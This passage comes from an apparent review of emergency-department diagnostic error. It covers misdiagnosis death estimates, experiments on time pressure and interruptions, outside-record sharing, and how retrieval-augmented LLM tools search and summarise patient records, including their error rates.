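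A rate based on one event is very uncertain. If the true rate were 0.05%, a quarter of the estimate, researchers following 503 patients would still see at least one death about 22% of the time. If it were 0.8%, four times the estimate, they would expect four deaths but would see one or none about 9% of the time. A single death is therefore compatible with either rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005% to 1.1%, the rates at which these probabilities fall to 2.5%. That range is equivalent to between 6,500 and 1.4 million American deaths a year.

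Newman-Toker and colleagues give this interval in the body of the review, call it "implausibly wide", and replace it with a range of 0.1% to 0.4% based on other evidence. Kristen Panthagani, an emergency medicine resident at Yale, criticized the estimate in the *Wall Street Journal*. Newman-Toker and colleagues replied there that two independent studies supported a rate of 0.2% to 0.3%, and that autopsy research agreed. In Freeman's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, Panthagani stands by her criticism and says she had already gone through each of those other studies.

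In Hautz's Swiss study, 8 of the 93 patients with a diagnostic error died (8.6%), compared with 25 of the other 662 (3.8%). If errors caused the whole difference of 4.8 percentage points, and American hospitals had the same rates, errors among admitted patients would cause a death in about 0.07% of all ED visits. The reviewers reached 0.19% to 0.29% by adding deaths among discharged patients, using the rate from Tenerife, so most of the corroborating figure comes from the small study that critics already distrusted. The Swiss difference is also uncertain. The odds of death were 2.4 times as high for patients with an error, with an interval from 1.05 to 5.5, and patients with complicated illnesses may be both harder to diagnose and more likely to die.

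The reviewers also cite data from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Among patients over 65 whom EDs sent home with a diagnosis that should not have been fatal, 0.12% died within a week. Because this figure includes deaths from any cause in a group far older than the average ED patient, it looks more like an upper limit on deaths from misdiagnosis in the first week after discharge than an estimate of them. It does not include later deaths.

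The autopsy comparison is indirect. About 3% of patients die within 30 days of an ED visit, according to Danish data, so a misdiagnosis death rate of 0.2% would account for about 6.7% of those deaths. Autopsy research suggests that hospitals miss a major diagnosis in about 8.4% of patients who die, but that figure includes missed diagnoses that would not have changed the patient's chance of survival.

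The 0.2% rate is possible, but a rate several times lower would fit most of this evidence about as well. Studies of return visits found four deaths in 436,173 visits, a much lower rate that would mean about 1,200 deaths a year nationally. Newman-Toker and colleagues are surely right that such studies miss most of the deaths.

### A larger American count

Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, used Medicare claims, which cover return visits to any hospital and deaths outside hospital. They examined 302,837 hospital admissions between 2016 and 2019 for ten dangerous conditions, including stroke, heart attack and spinal abscess. In 4.5% of these cases, an ED had sent the patient home in the nine days before admission.

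Some of those earlier visits would have been unrelated, such as one for a cut finger a week before a stroke. To estimate how many, the researchers picked random dates for Medicare patients of similar health and found that 1.2% had been to an ED and gone home in the nine days before. Subtracting this background rate leaves about 3.2% of admissions with a potential diagnostic error.

This rate is a share of patients with ten particular diseases, so it cannot be compared directly with the AHRQ review's 5.7%, which is a share of all visits. It also omits patients whom the ED admitted with the wrong diagnosis, those who died without returning to hospital, and errors that emerged after more than nine days. With a 30-day window, the rate rises to 5.3%. Still, Lin and colleagues found lower rates than the review did for most conditions.

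Patients with a potential error were slightly more likely to die within 30 days, at 15.7% against 14.9%. For bleeding around the brain the result was reversed, with 25.3% of patients dying after a potential error and 36.3% without one. Patients with a small bleed look less ill, so physicians miss more of them, and they are also more likely to survive. The delay itself is very unlikely to have saved anyone. Unless researchers compare patients who were equally ill at the first visit, this difference in severity can hide the harm done by errors.

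### The diagnoses that clinicians miss

Stroke causes more serious harm through ED misdiagnosis than any other condition, followed by heart attack, then aortic aneurysm and dissection. This ranking, from Newman-Toker and colleagues, relies on malpractice claims, which have the biases already described. The top three conditions account for 28% of serious harms and the top 15 for 68%.

Miss rates vary widely between diseases. Emergency clinicians initially miss about 1.5% of heart attacks, 17% of strokes and perhaps 56% of spinal abscesses, though the last figure comes from a study that mixed ED patients with clinic patients. Rarer diseases generally have higher miss rates. Heart attack has the lowest rate of these three, and any ED can run a blood test for it, whereas diagnosing a stroke in a dizzy patient may depend on the eye examination.

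The risk of a missed diagnosis depends as much on the symptoms as on the disease. Clinicians miss about 4% of strokes that cause weakness and about 40% of those that cause dizziness. In the review, the odds of a miss were 14 times as high with dizziness as with weakness or other motor symptoms. This ratio is larger than the tenfold difference in risk because odds compare misses with correct diagnoses rather than with all cases.

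ED physicians also diagnose stroke in patients who don't have it. In one European study, they initially diagnosed stroke in 31% of patients with a harmless ear disorder. A tool that warned of stroke in every dizzy patient would miss no strokes in these patients, but at least 95% of its warnings would be false.

### Features of the case, and causes in the chart

Hautz's team also tested what predicted an error. The odds tripled when the physician considered the patient's symptoms atypical for the diagnosis. The team found no such link with the patient's age or sex, the urgency of the case, the physician's experience or confidence, how difficult the physician found the diagnosis, crowding or noise. With only 93 errors, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of crowding or noise, but the result for atypical symptoms agrees with much other research.

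It also explains some apparently contradictory findings. Young people are more likely than old people to have a stroke missed, while old people seem more likely to have appendicitis missed. In both cases, the patients at greater risk are outside the typical age range for the disease. Newman-Toker and colleagues admit that this is "almost a truism", since clinicians are more likely to miss subtle cases than obvious ones.

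Subtlety is part of the problem itself, so it adds to intrinsic load that a tidier record screen would not remove. A decision support tool would have to make the case less subtle by supplying a missing fact, such as the dizzy woman's new dose, or a possibility that the physician had not considered. If physicians feel as sure when they are wrong as when they are right, they may also not consult an optional tool in the cases where they need it. Their sense that something doesn't fit would be a better prompt to consult it than a lack of confidence.

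In the largest set of American malpractice claims, 89% of diagnostic errors involved a failure of clinical judgement. ACEP objected in its letter that lawyers look for individuals to blame and that most medical errors arise from system failures. Hospital incident reports show a somewhat more even mix of causes. In one study of 214 errors, reviewers listed 615 contributing causes and classed 52% as cognitive, 31% as system failures and 17% as features of the illness or patient. Faulty checking and processing of information were much more common than lack of knowledge. Reviewers listed high workload 66 times, so it may have contributed to up to 31% of the errors.

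An error attributed to "clinical judgement" in a chart or legal file could have several causes. If overload makes people reason badly, its effects would appear in the records as bad reasoning. The file may show that a physician never ordered a scan, but not that three colleagues interrupted him while he was deciding. None of the studies in the review tested whether fatigue predicted errors.

Lack of skill would look the same. In a trial that the review mentions, ED teams with access to scans and consultants correctly diagnosed 9 of 68 patients who had inner-ear disorders. A specialist who was given a short history and recordings of the patients' eye movements correctly diagnosed 50. Expertise probably explains most of that gap, though the specialist also had the advantage of working outside the ED.

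### Crowding and missed diagnoses

If load causes diagnostic errors, crowded days should have more of them. The AHRQ review found only two studies of same-day crowding. In one, crowding was associated with 22% lower odds of a missed heart attack, and in the other it had no association with missed strokes. The stroke study found more errors when the visit was incomplete, for instance because the patient walked out, and crowding probably makes incomplete visits more common.

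*Emergency Department Boarding, Crowding, and Error* (Kolikof, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) studied 250,049 visits to a Boston ED over five years. A hospital committee had found an error in 1,238 of them. Patients who arrived during the most crowded quarter of the time had an error rate 19% lower than those in the least crowded quarter, after adjustment for age, sex and urgency. Boarders, admitted patients still waiting in the ED for a bed, had an error rate 60% higher than other patients.

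The lower rate at crowded times is weak evidence that crowding is safe. The committee counted errors of every kind, and Kolikof and colleagues could not separate out the diagnostic ones. The committee also learned of many cases through reports from staff, who may file fewer when they are busy. The measure of crowding describes the department when the patient arrived, not when the error happened. The higher rate among boarders also has several possible explanations, including long stays, which give more time for errors.

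Crowding might prevent some missed diagnoses if it leads physicians to admit more patients. EDs that send more of their patients home miss more strokes and heart attacks. The odds of a missed stroke were 6.3 times as high on days when an ED discharged an unusually large share of its patients as on days when it discharged few. Handel and colleagues found more admissions under heavier load, and a ward team can notice when an admitted patient has the wrong diagnosis. A busy physician could therefore reason worse and still send fewer stroke patients home.

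Crowding is a poor measure of an individual physician's load. Researchers measure crowding by occupancy, waiting-room numbers, length of stay and other figures, and *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding* warns that this variety makes studies hard to compare. Physicians in a full department may have manageable lists if there are enough staff, and a physician in a quiet department may still have ten patients. Most reviews of records identify wrong diagnoses without information about what else the physician was dealing with at the time.

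## Experiments on time pressure and interruptions

In an experiment, researchers can give every physician the same vignettes, randomly choose which physicians must hurry or which cases to interrupt, and check the answers against a known diagnosis.

### Two explanations of diagnostic error

Several of these experiments grew out of a dispute about why physicians misdiagnose patients. One explanation, associated with the emergency physician Pat Croskerry, draws on the same dual-process theory as the AHRQ brief. According to this explanation, physicians go wrong by trusting fast, intuitive thinking when slow, analytical thinking would have caught the mistake, so they should slow down. Monteiro (2013), in *The influence of task demands and experience on diagnostic accuracy*, traces this advice partly to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who tells people in doubt to "slow down, and ask for reinforcement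 from System 2", his name for analytical thinking.

The other explanation, associated with Geoffrey Norman and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada, is that errors come from missing knowledge. A physician who has never learned what a disease looks like will not recognise it quickly or work it out slowly, because both kinds of thinking draw on the same memory. Diagnosis should therefore improve a lot with experience but little with extra time.

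The two explanations imply different benefits from a tool that supplies medical knowledge, such as a list of the causes of dizziness. If physicians lack the knowledge, the tool should help even those with plenty of time, and should help the least knowledgeable most. If they have the knowledge but fail to use it, the tool should help unhurried physicians little, and a prompt to stop and reconsider should work about as well. Hurried physicians might still benefit from seeing a possibility they had overlooked, but they would have to take the time to consult the tool.

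### Telling physicians to hurry

For *Disrupting Diagnostic Reasoning* (2015), Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues recruited 152 residents who had just sat a Canadian licensing examination and 46 emergency physicians from Canada and the United States. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 general medicine cases on a computer. Each case showed the history, test results and an image, such as an X-ray, on one screen. The researchers gave a random half of the participants 30 minutes and a running clock, and told them to imagine a busy emergency department with a backlog of patients. They gave the other half 45 minutes and told them to consider all the data.

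The hurried group was faster and no less accurate. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference in accuracy of about four percentage points, according to Monteiro's thesis. Experience made a far bigger difference than time pressure, as emergency physicians scored 71% and residents 43%.

Dalal Alqahtani ran three similar experiments for a doctoral thesis, with senior internal medicine residents in Riyadh, and came to a different conclusion. Each resident diagnosed eight vignettes. In the first experiment, the hurried group saw two coloured bars after each case, one for the work left and one for the time left, which always showed them behind schedule. The bars hardly changed the residents' pace, so we can learn little from that experiment about the effects of speed. *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2016) added written warnings such as "Necessary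 to speed up, much behind schedule". The warnings were false, since there was no deadline, but the residents who saw them hurried and made more mistakes. A repeat with new residents, published in 2018, gave the same result.

The table shows accuracy as a share of the available marks, with half marks for a partly correct diagnosis.

| Experiment | Participants | Seconds per case, hurried and unhurried | Accuracy, hurried and unhurried |
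|---|---|---|---|
| Monteiro and colleagues | 46 emergency physicians | 55 and 73 (both groups of participants together) | 70% and 71% |
| | 152 residents | | 43% and 43% |
| Alqahtani, bars only | 37 residents, four straightforward cases | 97 and 108 | 80% and 81% |
| | The same residents, four complex cases | 191 and 205 | 25% and 26% |
| Alqahtani, bars and warnings, 2016 | 42 residents | 96 and 152 | 33% and 51% |
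| Alqahtani, bars and warnings, 2018 | 75 residents | 86 and 182 | 44% and 53% |

The 2018 experiment also looked at how time pressure might lower accuracy. Hurried residents reported more stress than unhurried ones, 5.8 against 4.7 on a nine-point scale. When asked afterwards which other diagnoses they had considered, hurried residents named 0.37 plausible ones per case, against 0.51 in the unhurried group. The analysis could not show that time pressure lowers accuracy through stress and a shortage of alternatives, as the published abstract concludes, because the researchers collected both measures after the residents had finished diagnosing and so had to leave accuracy out of their statistical model.

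A newer experiment, *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* (Monick and Zhang, 2025), imposed a real time limit. Thirty-nine emergency physicians and senior residents read a vignette of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and some had only 62 seconds to read it. The limit had no statistically significant effect on whether they listed the clot among their top three diagnoses. Among the 32 who did list it, those with the limit were more likely to put it first, though the estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 13, interval 1.4 to 121). Perhaps hurrying made them commit to the most recognisable diagnosis. If so, it helped here because that diagnosis was correct, but it would have hurt them in a case built to mislead.

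The wording of the vignette had a clearer effect. One version opened with the key details and used the textbook term "hemoptysis", while the other scattered the same facts through the text and used "blood-tinged sputum". Physicians who read the first version were more likely to list the clot as their first diagnosis. A nurse's triage note or a software summary could influence a physician's diagnosis in the same way even if it contained no errors.

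### Interrupting them

Monteiro and colleagues also interrupted half of the cases. Participants heard a four-digit telephone extension that they had to remember, and then a multiple-choice medical question replaced the case on the screen until they answered it correctly. Accuracy was practically the same with and without interruptions. The interrupted cases took about 8 seconds longer, not counting the time spent on the question. The emergency physicians recalled 84% of the extensions and the residents 74%, so they had not ignored the interruptions. But the case came back after the question, so anyone who had lost track could reread it.

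Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, expected to find harm and made three attempts, all with residents in Saudi Arabia:

- They interrupted 20 of 42 residents with word puzzles after 15 seconds of reading. The interrupted group scored 0.88 out of 2 per case and the others 0.91. Times were 388 and 319 seconds per case, a difference that could be chance.
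- They interrupted about half of 78 residents with realistic requests, such as an intern's question about another patient. Each request came between the history and the examination findings, and nobody could go back to the history. Scores were 0.95 and 0.94. The interrupted group took 699 seconds per case against 505, though some of that may be the time they spent writing replies.
- They made the same realistic requests to 15 of 30 emergency medicine residents and put all 30 under time pressure with Alqahtani's bars and warnings. The interrupted group got 42% of cases at least partly right and the others 37%. They took 98 and 82 seconds per case, again a difference that could be chance.

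In the hardest of the three tests, realistic requests interrupted residents, who could not look back at the case afterwards. They had to remember the patient's history while answering a question about someone else, but their accuracy still did not fall.

An interruption in an ED may itself be urgent. For example, a nurse might hand a physician an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, from a patient in the waiting room. The physician then has seconds to decide whether it shows a major heart attack. Soares, Price and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* with 35 emergency physicians, from interns to attendings. The physicians watched videos that imitated a medical student presenting complicated patients, and had to remember the details. Every minute, the researchers paused the video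 and gave them an ECG, a chest X-ray or a laboratory result to interpret in 15 seconds. Later, the physicians watched other videos without interruption and then read a matching set of ECGs with no time limit.

Physicians classified 89% of the ECGs correctly when switching tasks and 91% when uninterrupted, a difference well within chance. Inferior heart attacks, which affect the lower wall of the heart, were much harder to recognise than others. The odds of reading them correctly were about a twelfth of those for tracings without a heart attack. This was true in both conditions, so switching did not cause the difficulty. Switching did seem to matter when physicians were unsure. Readings that they rated 3 or lower out of 5 for confidence were less accurate during task switching, while confident readings were about equally accurate in both conditions.

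Only the interrupted readings had a 15-second limit, so time pressure may explain that result as well as switching does. Everyone also did the interrupted session first, so practice could have improved the later readings. Both design features should have made switching look worse than it is, which makes the small overall difference more reassuring. A physician who is unsure of a tracing could reasonably ask for a minute to study it.

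In these experiments, interruptions added some time but did not measurably reduce accuracy. The added time may be small. Ratwani and colleagues counted a dozen interruptions an hour in American EDs, so a delay of 8 seconds for each would total less than two minutes an hour, not counting the interruptions themselves.

### Why the time-pressure results disagree

Alqahtani first suggests that the results conflict with McMaster's because the McMaster researchers applied less pressure. The figures partly support this. Monteiro's hurried participants took 25% less time than the unhurried ones, while the warnings in Riyadh cut time by 37% in one experiment and 53% in the other. Even Monteiro's unhurried participants had a 45-minute limit, while those in Riyadh had none, so Monteiro may have compared fast work with fairly fast work. However, the Riyadh experiment with the larger cut in time had the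 smaller loss of accuracy, nine points rather than eighteen, though both estimates are imprecise with groups of this size.

The studies also used different kinds of pressure. Monteiro's deadline was real but loose, since 20 cases at 55 seconds each take about 18 of the 30 minutes. The Riyadh residents had no real deadline, but after each case they read that they were falling behind. Worrying about this could have taken attention they needed for the next case. A warning and a real shortage of time may also do more harm together than either alone.

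Alqahtani also suggests that time matters only for cases of moderate difficulty, because physicians don't need extra time for easy cases and can't use it on cases that are too hard for them. In the experiment with bars only, residents spent twice as long on the complex cases and still earned only a quarter of the marks. But the McMaster cases were not too hard for the emergency physicians, who scored about 70% whether they hurried or not. When Alqahtani reanalysed the four hardest cases in the 2016 experiment, the effect of time pressure was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.08). This is weak evidence that the effect had disappeared, because halving the number of cases makes any real difference harder to detect.

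Experience might protect physicians from time pressure, because experienced physicians recognise more cases immediately. Hurrying had no visible effect on accuracy among the more experienced half of the 2016 residents, but this comparison involved about 20 people and was chosen after the results were in. The experience explanation fits Monteiro's emergency physicians but not her residents, who had less experience and were just as unaffected. The strength and kind of pressure therefore seem to explain the differing results better, though nobody has tested both procedures on the same cases.

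### More time or more knowledge

The McMaster group has more than one experiment to support its case against slowing down. In another, described in Monteiro's thesis, residents diagnosed cases quickly and then reviewed each one, free to change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 61.5%. Residents told to take their time from the start scored 64%, against 60% for the fast group, a difference that could be due to chance. Senior residents scored 65% and junior residents 55%. Two trials of "cognitive forcing strategies", which teach physicians to watch for their own biases, also found no benefit.

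Some of the group's other evidence is less convincing. Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012), in *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, found that faster diagnoses were more often correct. Physicians are quick with cases they recognise, so this does not show that hurrying a puzzled physician is harmless or that intuition beats deliberation. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) pooled experiments on whether physicians decide better after a period of distraction than after conscious thought, and found no significant benefit from distraction.

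Some evidence also suggests that some kinds of reflection help. Silvia Mamede, a co-author of Alqahtani's 2016 and 2018 experiments, developed a structured method in which physicians review the findings for and against each diagnosis, and reported better accuracy in several studies. Monteiro objects that the method takes too much time and effort for many medical settings. Alqahtani cites a large study of a certification examination in which residents improved their answers by reconsidering them, especially on complex questions.

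The knowledge account explains the large effect of experience and the small effect of a second look, although experience involves more than knowledge and researchers cannot assign it at random. The account cannot easily explain why the hurried residents in Riyadh were less accurate. The researchers allocated residents at random, so the hurried and unhurried groups should have had about the same medical knowledge, yet the hurried group used less of it. The two accounts are compatible if knowledge limits what physicians can diagnose and lack of time stops them from reaching that limit.

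van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, came closer to testing a tool that supplies knowledge. They gave 109 people, of whom 85 were final-year medical students and the rest physicians and nurses, 16 clinical questions to answer unaided. The participants then answered the same questions again with a search engine for medical literature, which used no AI to write answers. They had three, six or nine minutes to search for each one.

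| How pressed for time participants felt | Correct unaided | Correct with search | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 |
| Medium pressure | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 |
| Low pressure | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 |

Participants with ample time gained nearly 29 points, as the knowledge account predicts. Rethinking the question could explain some of that gain, but Monteiro's residents gained only one point that way. The much smaller gain under time pressure shows how a useful tool could help less in an ED. Participants who felt rushed were also more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one after searching.

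The contrast between the rows is probably exaggerated, because the researchers assigned the time limits at random but grouped the results by how pressed participants said they felt. Someone who finds the answer in one minute feels little pressure, so questions that were easy to search probably ended up in the bottom row. Most participants were also students, who had more to learn from a search than an experienced emergency physician would. Still, the shortest limit, three minutes, was much longer than the one minute that Yale's attending physicians spent reading a patient's record. A tool for the ED would have to supply knowledge much faster than a literature search does.

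### What a quiet room leaves out

Written cases measure diagnostic skill, and Monteiro points out that emergency physicians outperform residents on them, as expected. But the cases may strain working memory too little to show how a shift affects that skill. Monteiro's emergency physicians took part outside working hours, in a quiet place of their choice, and spent about a minute on each case. They could reread the findings whenever they liked and had no other patients to keep in mind, whereas an attending physician near the end of a shift may have eight patients and a half-remembered blood result.

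A patient's behaviour can also distract clinicians. *Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning* (2016) describes an experiment in which 74 residents diagnosed written vignettes that were identical except for whether the patient's behaviour was difficult or neutral. The difficult behaviour impaired the residents' reasoning.

Vignettes also remove the ways physicians cope with pressure. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* reviews interviews in which general practitioners working out of hours described "firefighting". They dealt with the immediate problem, stopped collecting information and made sure the patient had a reliable safety net. Handel and colleagues found that emergency physicians under load ordered more tests and admitted more patients. A participant who must type a single diagnosis can do none of this, so an experiment could overstate the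 harm that pressure does to patients as well as understate it.

The largest omission from the vignettes is the search for facts. An expert who knows the answer has already selected the information the physician needs and included it in every vignette. If the dizzy woman's case were a vignette, the text would include her new dose, and a physician who missed the cause would have either misread the case or not known that the drug could make her dizzy. In the ED, the physician may never see the dose, no matter how slowly they think or how much medicine they know.

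## Studies of tools that search and summarise a patient's history

Information an emergency physician needs may be in another hospital's records. A physician in Indiana described a patient with a tumour whose earlier size appeared only in an outside record. A new scan alone cannot show whether a tumour has grown, and the physician said that without the earlier measurement "he might have been discharged", possibly with a poor outcome.

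That account comes from Dixon, Ghimire and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on Emergency Clinician Use of Health Information Exchange*. Health information exchange is the electronic sharing of patient records between separate healthcare organisations. It is an older and simpler kind of retrieval tool that finds documents but leaves the clinician to read them. Tools that use an LLM to search and summarise records depend on this exchange for information about care at other hospitals.

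### How often clinicians open outside records

Dixon and colleagues interviewed 21 emergency clinicians from seven health systems in 2019 and early 2020. All of them had access to Indiana's health information exchange, which has operated since the late 1990s and covers more than 100 hospitals with EDs. Most said that an outside record had changed one of their decisions. One said it took five to ten minutes to find what they needed in the exchange. Others said that records from another hospital took 15 to 20 minutes, or up to an hour, to arrive.

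Even so, most of the clinicians estimated that they used the exchange for only about 20% of their patients, with individual estimates from 5% to 30%. Some of these estimates are probably too high, because several self-described frequent users had logged in only once or twice a month. A clinician who sees ten patients a shift and looks up 20% of them would use the exchange twice a shift.

Clinicians had good reasons to skip the search when a patient needed immediate treatment or had always gone to the same health system. Other reasons had more to do with the exchange's software. It listed documents newest first, and a few clinicians felt overwhelmed by how many there were. Its search box would have helped, but some clinicians did not know about it, and none could recall any formal training. The software also logged some of them out when they were interrupted, which happens several times an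 hour in an ED.

Some records were missing. Clinicians could not find anything from veterans' hospitals, and one said that most local patients saw the same cardiology provider, whose heart tracings almost never appeared. If the dizzy woman's cardiologist belonged to a practice whose records were missing, no software could find her new dose by searching the exchange.

### Effects on decisions, repeat tests and admissions

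In *Influence of Previous Emergency Department Visit Information on Care of Current Patients*, Noriega, Nañez and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much an outside record changes a physician's thinking. They chose 55 patients in El Paso, Texas, who had been to another hospital's ED within the previous three days. Two emergency medicine residents from a pool of 22 separately reviewed each patient. Each resident had up to seven minutes to read about the current visit and then four minutes to look at the earlier one.

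In 69% of the pairs, both residents said the earlier visit would change their approach, and in 78% both said they would ask the patient different questions. But in 53% of pairs, the residents disagreed about whether the information would affect their decision to admit the patient. About half the pairs agreed that the record had at least moderate value.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of the exchange. The residents did not write down a treatment plan before seeing the earlier visit, so the changes they reported were predictions about their own behaviour. The patients were also those most likely to benefit. Noriega and colleagues cite figures showing that 8.2% of American ED patients return within three days, and that 32% of those returns are to a different institution. On those numbers, only about 26 in every 1,000 patients would resemble those in the study.

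Imaging orders are easier to count than clinicians' changes of mind, but studies disagree on whether access to outside records increases or reduces imaging. Turbow (2024) describes one study in which physicians with access to earlier imaging results had 40% to 70% higher odds of ordering imaging, and another in which use of a health information exchange was associated with 25% fewer repeat scans. These results are hard to interpret partly because clinicians choose when to open outside records. The exchange will seem to cause extra tests if they use it mostly for complicated patients, who need more tests anyway, and to prevent tests if they use it mostly when they have time to think.

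Adler-Milstein, Linden and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic connectivity between hospital pairs*, avoided this problem by ignoring whether anyone opened a record. They used 2018 Medicare claims to find patients who had gone to two EDs within 30 days, then compared pairs of hospitals in the same exchange network with pairs that were not. Across 58,105 pairs of visits, the connected hospitals were no less likely to repeat a scan of the same body part.

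The study found no consistent link between exchange and admissions. When the two hospitals were connected, patients whom one ED had sent home were 1.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted at the second (interval 0.2 to 3.4), but patients who had recently left a hospital ward were 2.8 points more likely to be admitted (interval 0.5 to 5.1).

If clinicians seldom read outside records, we would expect the average effect to be weak. For example, if reading the record prevents a repeat scan for one in ten patients whose record is read, and clinicians read it for a fifth of patients, then only one patient in fifty avoids a repeat scan. A study of claims could easily miss an effect that small. Some repeat scans are also necessary, for example to see whether a small bleed has grown. Patients who returned to the same hospital had fewer repeat scans and admissions than those who went elsewhere.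 This may be because the hospital had their complete records, or because staff remembered them.

Faster access to outside records may help too. The 2025 review *The Effects of Health Information Technology on Quality of Care* describes a study by Everson and colleagues of 2,163 ED patients whose clinicians used records from outside their own system. Getting those records an hour sooner was associated with a stay 53 minutes shorter and with slightly fewer scans and admissions. The study had no control group, and the shorter stays may reflect a smoothly running department that both fetches records and discharges patients quickly.

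### How retrieval-augmented generation works

An exchange can give a clinician 300 documents, but attending physicians in the Yale system spent a median of about one minute per visit reading the existing record. An LLM can process text much faster, but on its own it has no information about a particular patient and may produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model relevant documents when someone asks a question. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes it as a way to reduce hallucinations and make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

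A typical system for patient records has four steps:

1. **Splitting.** Software cuts the record into passages, often of a few hundred words, and stores the date and source of each.
2. **Searching.** A smaller model converts every passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the clinician's question in the same way and compares the lists.
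3. **Ranking.** The software puts the passages in order of similarity to the question and keeps the top few. Some systems then use a slower model to reorder them.
4. **Writing.** The LLM receives the question and the chosen passages, with an instruction to answer only from those passages and cite them.

The second step usually compares the two lists by cosine similarity. The software multiplies them number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the lists' geometric lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4) and a passage is (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24, each list has a length of 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) would score 0. Many systems also search for exact words, which helps with drug names and laboratory codes.

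The score measures whether a passage is about the same thing as the question, not whether it is true, current or medically important.

### One question about the dizzy woman

Imagine that the two hospitals in the dizzy woman's city now share records, and that the blood-pressure tablet her cardiologist increased was lisinopril. The physician types, "Has any medicine that could cause dizziness changed recently?" The software finds these five passages, with invented scores:

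| Passage | Age | Content | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear clinic note | 6 years | Dizzy when turning over in bed; better after treatment | 0.74 |
| Discharge summary | 2 years | Light-headed on lisinopril 20 mg; dose cut to 10 mg | 0.71 |
| Medication list | 14 months | Lisinopril 10 mg daily, and six other drugs | 0.66 |
| Cardiologist's letter, first part | 2 weeks | Blood pressure still high; lisinopril increased | 0.63 |
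| Cardiologist's letter, second part | 2 weeks | New dose 20 mg daily; kidney test due | 0.52 |

The best answer needs two of these documents, which show that the cardiologist doubled the dose two weeks ago and that the same dose made her light-headed once before.

If the software keeps only the top three passages, the LLM never receives the letter. It may answer that the patient takes 10 mg of lisinopril and that the record contains no recent change. This omission is hard to notice because every document the answer cites is real. The letter ranked low because it doesn't mention dizziness, which the patient did not yet have when the cardiologist wrote it.

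With four passages, the LLM receives the information that the dose went up but not the new dose, because the software split the letter in the middle. It may then correctly report the increase, citing the letter, but give her current dose as 10 mg, citing the outdated medication list. Or it may invent a plausible detail, such as an increase to 15 mg or a warning from the cardiologist to stand up slowly. The physician would have to open the letter to find that it contains no such warning.

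Designers can reduce these errors, but the fixes usually have drawbacks. Keeping more passages makes an omission less likely but gives the model more irrelevant text to sort through. Favouring recent documents would bring the letter to the top but might push out the two-year-old discharge summary, which contains the best clue. Overlapping the passages would keep the new dose next to the drug's name, but it would not help with a medication list that nobody has updated.

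### Errors in LLM summaries

Kornblith and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted such errors in summaries of 100 randomly chosen adult visits to the ED of the University of California, San Francisco. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, each summarised every visit, and the researchers checked the summaries for inaccurate information, invented information and clinically important omissions.

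| Share of GPT-4 summaries | |
|---|---|
| With inaccurate information | 10% |
| With invented information | 42% |
| With a clinically relevant omission | 47% |
| With none of these errors | 33% |

Only 10% of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries were free of errors, so the newer model was a clear improvement. Both models are now several generations old, and current ones would very likely do better on the same visits. But the task was easier than summarising a history, because each summary covered only one ED visit. The dizzy woman's record spans years and two hospitals, and its documents contradict each other.

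Inaccuracies and invented details were most common in the summary's plan for the patient. Omissions occurred mainly in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. For example, a dizzy patient's summary could leave out the eye examination.

Most of the errors were minor. The average score for potential harm was 0.57 out of 7, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. Three errors are too few to give a reliable rate. But even if only one summary in 200 contained such an error, a large ED seeing 300 patients a day would have one or two to catch each day.

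Omissions take more work to catch than invented statements. A clinician can check an invented statement by opening the document it cites, but to find an omission they would have to read the record itself, which the summary was meant to save them from doing. Experiments with deliberately wrong output examine whether clinicians do check.

Error rates from different studies are hard to compare because "clinically relevant" depends on the reviewer. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people judged LLM output and found weaknesses in how reliable and generalisable the judgements were. They grouped the qualities that reviewers assessed into quality of information, reasoning, style, safety and trust. The clinician's workload is not among them, so a summary could score well on all five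 and still take longer to read and verify than the clinician had available.

The Indiana interviews allow a rough estimate of how much time a tool could save. If clinicians now open outside records for a fifth of patients, and a tool saved five minutes of searching each time, it would save an average of one minute per patient. At two patients an hour, that is a welcome but small saving of 16 minutes in an eight-hour shift, minus the time spent checking the tool's output. A tool might do more good by searching the records of the other four-fifths, which nobody opens at present, but for those patients it would add reading time rather than save it.

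### Triage with guidelines and similar cases

Retrieval can also draw on documents that are not about the patient. Wong and Wong built a triage tool for Princess Margaret Hospital in Hong Kong that looks up the relevant parts of the city's triage guidelines and similar cases from a database of 3,000 visits to the same ED in 2024. An LLM, DeepSeek-V3, then assigns the patient to one of five categories, from critical (see at once) to nonurgent (see within three hours).

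They tested it on 236 real triage notes from a different year, 2023. Two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience categorised each patient without knowing the original category or what happened later, and a third settled their disagreements. The same LLM also categorised the patients without retrieval.

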